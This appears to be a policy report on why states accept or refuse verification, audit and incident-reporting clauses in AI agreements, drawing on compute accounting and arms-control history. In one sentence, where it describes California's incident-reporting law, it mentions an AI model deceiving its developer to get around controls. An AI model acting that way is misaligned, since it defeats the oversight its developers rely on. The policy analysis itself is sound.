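# Which states accept verification, audit and incident-reporting clauses in AI agreements, and why

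## What the clauses ask of a state, and what counts as adopting them

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) sets rules that governments accept for themselves and for the companies on their territory. The rules might cap the size of new AI systems, require safety tests before release, or commit the parties to fund research together. Few governments will restrict such an important technology just because a rival promises to do the same, so most proposals add clauses on what information each party must share and who may carry out inspections. Governments have accepted such clauses for decades in nuclear energy, chemical weapons, air travel and banking, but some much more readily than others.

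In AI agreements, the clauses mostly concern compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the amount of calculation these perform. Chips are countable and sit in buildings that draw a lot of power, while data and algorithms are far easier to copy and hide.

### Three kinds of clause

A verification clause lets the other parties to an agreement collect evidence and judge whether a state is keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the examined state the Prover and the examining one the Verifier; in an agreement between rivals, each is usually both. States can collect some evidence without permission, using satellites and signals intelligence, known in arms control as national technical means. Collecting the rest requires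 access. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place under the state's control. In a challenge inspection, they come at short notice because one party suspects a violation and demands the visit. The inspectors' findings go to other governments or to an international body. If the findings are evidence of a breach, the other parties may demand an explanation, impose sanctions or leave the agreement. The same visit may also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, which is the transparency-security trade-off.

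Under an audit clause, outside reviewers judge on a schedule whether a state's laws, agencies or facilities meet an agreed standard. The auditors often spend more time with the regulator than with the firms it regulates. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification and find the model in civil aviation, shipping and finance. They expect the examined state to prefer it because its own regulator can keep foreigners away from its most valuable secrets. They expect the examining states to prefer direct access because it yields more reliable information. A state that does badly in an audit normally gets a list of shortcomings and a deadline for fixing them. If it doesn't fix them, the findings can be published or the state can lose recognition.

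Some proposals for AI go much further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes audits of models, information security and company governance for any AI development that uses more than a set amount of compute. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI systems, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. That power is close to a licensing authority's, and a government that tolerates aviation audits might well refuse it.

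A reporting clause requires the state itself to supply information. An incident report is a notice to other states or an international body that something has gone wrong. A declaration is a regular statement by a state of its own relevant activities, facilities or stocks. An honest report of an accident usually carries no penalty under the clause, though it may embarrass the reporting state or harm its trade. A state breaches the clause by staying silent or reporting falsely, and outsiders can seldom detect either without some means of verification. Harack and colleagues count reporting as a mild form of verification, but the two are worth distinguishing because a government controls what others learn when it writes its own report and largely gives up that control when it admits inspectors.

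### What the clauses would reach in AI

The simplest thing to verify is a state's inventory of AI chips. The state would declare how many chips are on its territory and where, and inspectors would visit, count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if inspectors had access to the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and found that on-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations each appeared in seven.

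Verification is harder for chips that nobody declares. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their corporate owners. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China without a named owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail, as better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous system requires.

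An inventory shows what chips a state owns but not what the chips are doing. To learn that, inspectors would need data-centre logs, which record which programs ran on which chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can document 7 million of them, a hidden project could have used at most 200,000, and the inspectors need only determine whether that would have been enough for a forbidden training run. To test the log, they would re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare results. The method works less well when developers spread one training run over many sites, because small amounts of undocumented chip-hours at each site add up.

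*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers must show that the declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and that no undeclared uses exist. A reporting clause supplies the declarations, but only access or intelligence can address the undeclared uses.

Model tests raise a different difficulty. The examiner has to know that the model being tested is the one the developer actually deploys, but the developer does not want to hand over the model, nor the examiner the test questions. Some current chips have a secure mode that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even a perfect procedure would not remove the limits of the tests themselves.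 Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute judged in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. An audit could therefore establish that a government runs its tests properly, but many advocates want audits to establish more than that.

What a state must report under an incident-reporting clause depends mostly on how "incident" is defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares what triggers a report under existing laws. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers harm that has already happened, with deadlines of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours where people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and its definition can include events before any harm occurs, such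 as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. New York has adopted California's definition. All of these laws require companies to report to a public authority at home. An international clause would also require that authority to report to foreign governments, and two states with different definitions could both comply while sending quite different reports.

The table orders the main methods by how much access they give outsiders, or outsiders' devices, to a state's AI work, starting with those that need no consent. It draws on two sources. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates ways of locating chips by maturity and invasiveness.

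| Method | What other states learn | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images, customs and financial records | Large data centres, movements of chips | In use in other fields; small or disguised sites escape | Wasil and colleagues |
| Location check by signal delay between a chip and trusted servers | A chip's approximate position | Novel | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
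| Remote video inspection | Which chips stand in a hall | Relatively established | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| On-site inspection of data centres and chip factories | Chip counts, identifiers, logs, factory output | Established in other fields | Wasil and colleagues |
| Interviews with staff | Any breach that staff know of | Ready; fails if accomplices lie well | Baker and colleagues |
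| Network taps and power sensors beside the chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Needs research and trusted manufacture | Baker and colleagues |
| Security features inside the chips | The same, with the smallest margin of error | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacement | Baker and colleagues |
| Inspection of AI developers | Code, training records, safety practice | Closest precedent is nuclear inspection | Wasil and colleagues |

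This order is debatable. Harack and colleagues think that well-designed hardware would expose less than a human visitor, because it could check a narrow question of compliance and keep everything else encrypted. If the taps and sensors work as their designers hope, they belong much nearer the top of the order. Scher and Thiergart observe that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a government that wants strong verification today has to accept people in its buildings. If it waits some years, it may be able to offer a sealed device instead.

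### What existing hardware can verify

The subject of an agreement determines how demanding its clauses must be. Harack and colleagues examined five families of agreement under deliberately harsh assumptions: that developers can split training across small data centres, that algorithms improve fast, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover that secret work too.

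Agreements to pool resources toward a common goal are rated verifiable today, because joint institutions give their members enough information to see where the money or chips go. Agreements to share knowledge or chips are also rated verifiable today, provided the sender can accept the risk of misuse, and five years of serious effort would hardly change that. Rules on what data centres compute, including limits on training, are rated unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of effort. Joint preparation for AI emergencies is rated unverifiable today and possibly verifiable after the same period. Rules on AI-enabled weapons remain hard to verify, with ratings of "very limited" now and "limited" later.

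In one design, new devices on a data centre's network cables would record a cryptographic commitment, a short string that identifies the passing data without revealing it. The operator would later bring the actual data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have inspected and guard together. The string would prove that nobody had swapped the data. Automated tests would then run on it, and only the verdict would leave the centre. A second design would use the secure mode of existing chips instead of the network devices. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme at a few key sites would take about one year, and that a broader, sturdier system would take one to three years of intense work. They concede that nobody yet knows whether a neutral data centre can be made secure enough.

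That concession matters more than the headline estimate. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and concluded that those most necessary for treaties, such as meters inside chips that count operations, are also the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough such chips are in use. Much of the gap between the two timetables arises because engineers could add external devices to existing data centres, while on-chip meters require new chips. Both timetables start only once governments or companies fund the work. All these estimates concern technical feasibility, whereas the 2026 arrangements between the United States and China do not include even low-tech inspections.

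### Signing, ratifying, implementing, complying

A state adopts a clause by consenting to it, and some forms of consent are more binding than others. When a minister signs a treaty, the state normally shows that it intends to be bound, but takes on little more than a duty not to undermine the treaty. Ratification formally binds the state, in many countries after a vote in the legislature. Governments can instead make a political commitment, which is not legally binding.

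States can take years to ratify a treaty they have signed. More than 180 states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, but it has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Its organisation has prepared protocols for on-site inspections over areas of up to 1,000 square kilometres, as Wasil and colleagues note, but no party can request an inspection until the treaty is in force.

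Implementation is the domestic work that follows consent. Foreign inspectors cannot enter a private data centre unless national law lets them, and a government cannot pass on incidents that its companies have no duty to disclose. Domestic rules on incident reporting are sparse. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of serious-incident reporting, against 78 confirmed absences. It counts 45 provisions on AI in Australia and 44 in the United Kingdom, but only two in each country on serious incidents. Most of these governments would have to legislate before they had much to report under an international clause.

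A state may also have to comply when doing so harms its interests, such as by opening a facility that its defence ministry would rather keep shut or reporting an accident that will embarrass its national champion. Years may pass before a clause requires this. Harack and colleagues design their schemes for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that follows the rules only to the extent that it expects to be caught breaking them. This is a harsh view of governments, but a sensible one when deciding how far to rely on a signature.

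The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of implementation, and a worse one of compliance when compliance is burdensome. States get credit as soon as they sign, while the burdens come later or never. Many signatories have nothing to inspect. A hundred states without a large data centre could accept inspections of large data centres without giving anything up, and together they would probably place less compute under inspection than the United States or China would alone. Some signatories also attach a carve-out, a reservation or exemption that keeps certain sites, information or activities outside the clause, and they tend to exempt the sites most important to inspect.

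### Why parties and non-parties differ from the start

Suppose that 60 of 100 governments already intend to test AI models before release, and that a treaty requiring such tests changes no government's behaviour. Of the willing governments, 55 join, and 5 of the unwilling join for the sake of appearances. Ten years later, 55 of the 60 parties (92 per cent) run the tests, compared with 5 of the 40 non-parties (about 13 per cent), so the treaty looks very effective even though it had no effect.

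States tend to join agreements they already mean to keep, so in a plain comparison of parties with non-parties, differences that existed before the treaty look like its effects. Strict clauses strengthen this selection effect. If inspectors can come at short notice, an insincere government has reason to stay out, so membership is better evidence of a government's intentions but still no proof that the treaty influenced its behavior. Selection can also mislead in the other direction, because a government may keep every rule in the treaty but stay out to protect unrelated military secrets from inspectors.

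Better evidence comes from comparing the same state's behavior before and after it joined, and from cases where a party's interests changed and the clause became a burden. Drafting records also help. If a government removed challenge inspections from a text and then signed the rest, the removal is better evidence of its position than the signature.

### Four explanations

The strategic-interest explanation is that a government accepts a clause when the assurance it gains about its rivals is worth more to it than the secrets and freedom of action it gives up. The domestic-institutions explanation is that acceptance depends on who must approve the clause and carry it out at home, from legislatures and courts to the inspected firms, and on regime type (democracy, single-party state, personal dictatorship, military government or monarchy). The legitimacy explanation is that states accept scrutiny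 from bodies whose rules they helped to write and whose inspectors they consider impartial. The fourth explanation, benefits and pressure, is that states consent because membership brings technology, markets or money, or because staying out brings sanctions and exclusion.

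## Strategic interest: when inspection costs more than it assures

Governments have built most of their weapons without any agreed limit, although arms races are expensive and rivals could save money by stopping together. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who comes to count missiles also sees how well the base is defended. The paper argues that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, accounts for too little, because a government that meant to comply could end that fear by letting its rival inspect.

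### The model

Coe and Vaynman describe a game in which state A wants to prevent state B from arming. In each round, A either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own, or offers B a settlement of their dispute. If A makes an offer, B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection ends the game in conflict. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. This probability is higher when B is open, but openness also improves A's prospects in a conflict, because A's armed forces can use what the monitors learn.

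Without a deal, B arms and refuses inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix that B refuses them even though A already knows that B is arming. B does so to avoid weakening itself in a possible conflict, so its refusal is poor evidence that it is hiding a forbidden programme.

Under a deal, B does not arm and A makes more generous offers in return. B will keep its side if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

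The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. W is what B gets once armed, and V is what it gets if A catches and punishes it. The expected gain is W − V times the chance of success, minus the cost of trying. On the left-hand side, S is what the deal saves the two states together. B risks losing this reward if its new weapons appear or if A catches it trying, and the bracket gives the probability that either happens. The factor δ discounts payoffs that arrive in the next round.

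If satellites and spies make τ high enough, the two states can have a deal without inspections. Otherwise, B has to allow inspections, but they must not reveal so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Monitoring therefore has a minimum, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, and a maximum, which they call the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

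Mistrust alone therefore can't prevent an agreement. If inspections gave away nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B was arming and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. The appendix also extends the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other. In that version, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to rule out a deal.

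### An example with numbers

A simplified example shows how little room there can be between the minimum and the maximum. The example and its arbitrary numbers are this report's, not Coe and Vaynman's.

Suppose a state gains 4 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 6 if it is caught. If inspectors detect cheating with probability p, the state's average gain from cheating is 4(1 − p) − 6p, which falls to zero at p = 0.4. Inspectors therefore need at least a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation to deter it. The access that gives them this chance reduces the inspected state's security by 10p². The state gains 2 from the deal, so it will tolerate inspections as long as 10p² is no more than 2, which allows p to reach about 0.45. A deal is therefore possible when p is between 0.40 and about 0.45.

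Now suppose the forbidden activity shares buildings with ordinary civilian and military work, which doubles the security cost to 20p². The maximum falls to about 0.32, below the 0.40 that inspectors need, so no deal is possible even though neither state has become more hostile or more inclined to cheat.

The example follows Coe and Vaynman's model, except that the inspected state treats the exposure of its secrets as a harm in itself. They derive the maximum from what the inspecting state might do with the secrets it learns.

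### Iraq and the interwar powers

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections. American intelligence could not determine from outside whether Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect.

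Inspectors in Iraq had to see the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose task was to conceal it. Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the obstructed visits were to sites of this kind, and that captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

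This evidence, much of it from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, counts heavily against the older view that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have admitted the inspectors and there would have been no war in 2003. That claim is harder to accept, because a government already trying to remove Saddam may have wanted more than disarmament, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

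The period between the world wars provides a cleaner comparison, because the same great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. They limited warships through the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which contained no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Conscription, by contrast, could rapidly expand an army, and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers.

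Inspections could have solved that problem. Allied supervisors had checked Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French conceded that the supervision worked. France wanted inspections in any deal on land or air forces. Britain refused because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

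Britain was hiding a weakness, partly from an ally. A government whose AI data centres are less impressive than it claims would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

A rival explanation is that the interwar powers limited offensive weapons but not defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman searched the British and American records and found little support for this, partly because each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive. The naval treaties also depended heavily on politics, which the theory does not explain. Japan and Germany abandoned the limits in the 1930s, even though ships were still as easy to count.

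### Dual use, and where AI data centres fit

Coe and Vaynman chose three settings, the third being the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important but not representative. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined a broader set of 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

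"Dual Use Deception" (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies each technology on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is built, where it is deployed and how fast it could be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access, and if the technology is also widely used, each visit exposes more unrelated secrets.

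| Type of technology | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits, with several workable ways to monitor them |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Nuclear material | Limits on selected activities, with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Limits that states monitor from outside or through restricted inspections |
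| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and observers can't tell from outside which it is doing. States accepted inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are also highly integrated into the economy and the armed forces. The only agreement they find in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

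They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will look alike unless inspectors can study their inner workings, and governments will refuse that access because so many other systems will use the same algorithms. The forecast is plausible, but it goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that merely enhance other weapons, such as electricity. They describe AI as a similar enabling technology.

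A data centre is a better candidate for inspection than an algorithm. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Like silos, they are hard to hide, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who measured one training run could learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that even inspectors who only certify the amount of compute might learn what security systems protect the building. Checking public AI services instead would miss secret uses such as cyber attacks, as Baker and colleagues note.

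Much therefore depends on the wording of the rule. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to establish what each computation was for, which keeps data centres in the dead zone. A limit on the size of all training runs would only require them to measure size. Data centres would then be more like warships, which inspectors can assess fairly easily but which are full of other people's secrets. The parties could reduce the exposure by confining large training runs to a few sites that do no other sensitive work. Coe and Vaynman mention an equivalent for the 1920s, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have made mechanised armies easy to detect but at ruinous cost to the civilian economy. Separate training sites would also be expensive, but far less so.

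The stakes of the agreement matter as much as the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that arms control for AI in general is unlikely, but that an agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might succeed even with a poor trade-off. In the numerical example, with the security cost doubled, inspections at the necessary p of 0.4 cost 3.2. A government that values the deal at 2 refuses, but one that has come to believe the danger is serious, and values the deal at 4, accepts the same inspections.

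### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley argues that improved technology will not necessarily help, even though it lets states see more while intruding less. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to infer things from data that the inspected state thought harmless. A series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption, these details could expose a national programme. The inspected state must also consider what its rival could learn with future software from data stored today.

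Daley expects this fear to reinforce itself. The inspected state restricts the data it hands over, the monitoring state becomes less certain and asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the deal use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. Better analysis restores some certainty but makes the inspected state more nervous about the data it still provides.

The argument builds on *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021), which examines whether a state can prove to its rival what a monitoring tool has and has not collected. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. A host can restrict where a human inspector goes and confiscate the inspector's notes, but can't check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is better because both sides can agree on its resolution and angle. AI tools offer little demonstrable control because governments keep their algorithms secret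 and even the designers can't fully explain the results. Vaynman concludes that small satellites should make agreements more likely and that AI analysis should make them less likely. This assessment is now five years old, and AI was much less capable then, but greater capability strengthens the worry about what a rival might infer.

Daley's remedy is monitoring that can separate evidence of compliance from secrets, a property he calls filterability. The monitoring system would reveal whether a state had complied and as little else as possible, and the inspected state could audit what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Missile inspectors used a simple filter of this kind in the 1980s, a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The neutral data centres and sealed devices that Harack and colleagues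 propose would be far more complex filters.

In the numerical example, a filter can make the deal possible again, but only narrowly. Removing 40 per cent of the doubled security cost of 20p² leaves 12p², which raises the maximum detection probability to about 0.41, above the 0.40 that inspectors need. If better analysis then extracts more from the filtered data and raises the cost by a tenth, the maximum falls to 0.39 and the deal is no longer possible. If sceptics at home insist on a detection probability of 0.5, the filter has to remove 60 per cent of the 20p².

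Better analysis could also help the deal by letting inspectors reach 0.40 with less access. Daley's loop tightens only if analysis exposes secrets faster than it improves detection. He argues that this can happen but doesn't measure whether it does. He also acknowledges that although researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, nobody has shown that a filter would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart assume that such a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. A rival that helped to develop the filter could also hide a backdoor in it and use it to fake compliance, a danger that *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* raises for any jointly built mechanism.

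### Leaders, laggards and the case for warning

In the example so far, both states benefit equally from a deal. A state that expects to keep its lead benefits less, because it gives up an advantage while the state that is behind gives up a race it was likely to lose.

If the security cost is again 10p² and the deal saves the leader 1 and the laggard 3, then at p = 0.4 each state bears a security cost of 1.6. The leader refuses because it would lose 0.6 by joining, while the laggard would gain 1.4. The laggard could still persuade the leader to join by conceding something worth between 0.6 and 1.4 in another dispute. Coe and Vaynman's model includes such concessions, since its states bargain over a whole set of issues. But if the leader expects AI to bring it permanent dominance, no concession the laggard would be willing to make is large enough. The main condition of Daley's proposal is therefore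 that neither side is confident that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly.

States that are behind don't always want limits. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing missiles and bombers at existing levels, but Coe and Vaynman note that this would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that China is unwilling to consider nuclear arms control until it has caught up with the United States. Any cap on AI training would have to resolve the same conflict, because a state that is behind wants a deal that stops the leader and lets others catch up, while the leader, if it wants a limit at all, wants one that preserves its lead.

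An agreement to give warning avoids this problem. Daley's test case is a deal between the United States and China under which each declares in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and lets the other monitor it. Both may train whatever they like, but they give up the ability to surprise each other. In return, they save some of the cost of emergency responses to imagined breakthroughs.

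Warning may also need less intrusive verification. If a state gains only 1.5 by hiding a run, because it could have carried out the same run openly, and the penalty remains 6, inspectors need a detection probability of 0.2. Even at the doubled security cost, that much access costs 0.8. But this advantage depends on the penalty staying high. A state loses less when a modest deal ends, and if the penalty falls to 2.25, inspectors again need a detection probability of 0.4.

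Timing matters more for warning than for most clauses, because detecting a secret training run gives no warning if the developer has already trained and copied the model. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe favour agreements on behaviour, whose effects are visible, over agreements on capabilities. Inspectors would have less to examine, but this approach has a similar weakness, because the other parties could respond only after the harm was done.

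### What strategic interest leaves unexplained

Coe and Vaynman assume that each government knows what every outcome is worth to the other. Their own account of Iraq contradicts this, since American officials largely failed to see how dangerous inspections were to Saddam. Officials within one government can also disagree about what an outcome is worth, even when they face the same rival and have the same secrets to protect. In 1984 the office of the US Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded chemical-weapons inspections at all military and government-owned sites, while the intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed them.

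Coe and Vaynman reply that such disputes arise only because of the trade-off. If inspections were harmless, both governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring satisfied their most suspicious faction. That may well explain why officials quarrel, but it doesn't predict which faction will win. Under the theory, two states with similar rivals, data centres and secrets should make the same choice. If one admits inspectors and the other refuses, the difference must come from something outside the model.

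The theory is also hard to test. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe a trade-off was largely from what officials said during the same negotiations the theory is meant to explain, and officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can always cite security concerns. Vaynman and Volpe do better by scoring the technology separately from the outcome, though they knew the outcomes when they assigned the scores.

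Finally, Coe and Vaynman's model covers only states that would arm without a deal, because a state that would never arm needs no agreement to stop it. Most governments are in that position with frontier AI, since they have no prospect of training such a system. Inspections of large data centres would do them almost no harm and reassure hardly anyone, so strategic interest gives them little reason to accept or reject the clause.

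## On-site inspection: who has accepted it in arms control

Rivals have asked to enter each other's military sites more often in arms control than in any other field, so its record best shows how governments with secrets to protect respond to an inspection clause. Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament institute at Uppsala University in Sweden, have compiled much of that record in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. Each mechanism is one procedure for checking compliance, so a treaty can have several.

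### Who inspects whom

In bilateral treaties the parties almost always inspect each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) found this arrangement in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms. In the 38 multilateral mechanisms, the parties inspect each other in 53 per cent of cases, a body created by the treaty does so in 26 per cent, and an existing organisation does so in 21 per cent. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) attributes the difference to the number of parties. Two governments can arrange mutual visits more easily than a hundred can, and an accused state has more trouble dismissing a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

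In some clauses, the parties promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which gather evidence from outside, or not to hide weapons from them. All 10 non-interference clauses and all 7 bans on concealment in the database come from bilateral treaties, such as the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. Such clauses are rare in multilateral treaties, but the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, forbids both interference and concealment. A multilateral AI treaty with such a clause would therefore have a precedent, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that it would be novel.

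In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification is, using weights they chose themselves. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 49, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, scored 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to political symmetry, since each superpower had as much reason and power as the other to demand access. Symmetry doesn't explain the Iran deal, because only Iran had to open its nuclear sites, which it did in return for sanctions relief. Unequal parties can therefore also agree to intrusive inspection when the inspected state gets something in return.

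The database covers what treaties say. It omits clauses that governments struck out during negotiations, and it can't show whether a government that signed would still admit inspectors ten years later. The histories of particular states, especially non-democratic ones, are more useful for that.

### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union first argued at length about inspectors over a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments in other countries could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but a small underground test looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted the right to send a team to the site of a suspicious tremor, as one of its negotiators recalls in an oral history from ADST (2016), an American diplomatic history association.

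Most of the bargaining was over the number of visits each year. The figures below come mainly from a chronology in *Time* and Kennedy's 1963 *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*.

| Date | Soviet position | American position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 3 a year | 20 a year |
| November 1961 | None | Inspections required |
| December 1962 to January 1963 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
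| April 1963 | Hints that it may withdraw the offer | Reportedly 30 over seven years |
| July 1963 | None | A partial ban without inspections |

A misunderstanding in late 1962 made matters worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean met a Soviet deputy foreign minister twice without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, the Soviet side came away believing that Washington would settle for two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, then learned that Washington had not made it.

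The number of visits was probably never the main obstacle. The two sides were only four apart, and the reported April proposal of slightly more than four a year nearly split the difference. In January 1963 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he still considered inspections unnecessary and was agreeing to a few only to remove the remaining differences. He had often called more than three a year tantamount to spying. Moscow had recent grounds for that suspicion, having shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site, and admitted that he did not fully understand the Soviet difficulty. The Soviet Union may have resisted partly because it was behind and had weaknesses to hide. In 1961 a Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, had defended new Soviet tests on the ground that the United States was ahead.

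Moscow also refused a worldwide detection network under a single administrator and wanted a three-man board to run it instead. For a time, it demanded a veto over every inspection.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. Within ten days the negotiators had initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side needed inspectors. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that the American envoy, Averell Harriman, guessed that Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China, which would not join. If Harriman was right, a treaty without inspections gave Khrushchev what he wanted, and he had no reason to accept foreign inspectors at his test sites. The American demand for inspections was also losing support at home. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the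 demand look unwarranted.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

For the next two decades the Soviet Union signed arms treaties that relied on satellites for verification. It also agreed in a 1976 treaty to allow American observers at some large peaceful nuclear explosions, but that treaty took effect only in 1990. In December 1987 it signed the INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah.

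Historians have offered several explanations for why Moscow accepted inspectors, one of them strategic. From 1983 the United States stationed missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, so a deal to remove them was worth more to Moscow than a test ban had been. Inspection would also give away fewer secrets, because satellites had already photographed most of what inspectors would see from a factory gate. This explains the treaty's value, but satellites had been good enough for arms control since 1972, and Moscow kept refusing inspectors for years after that.

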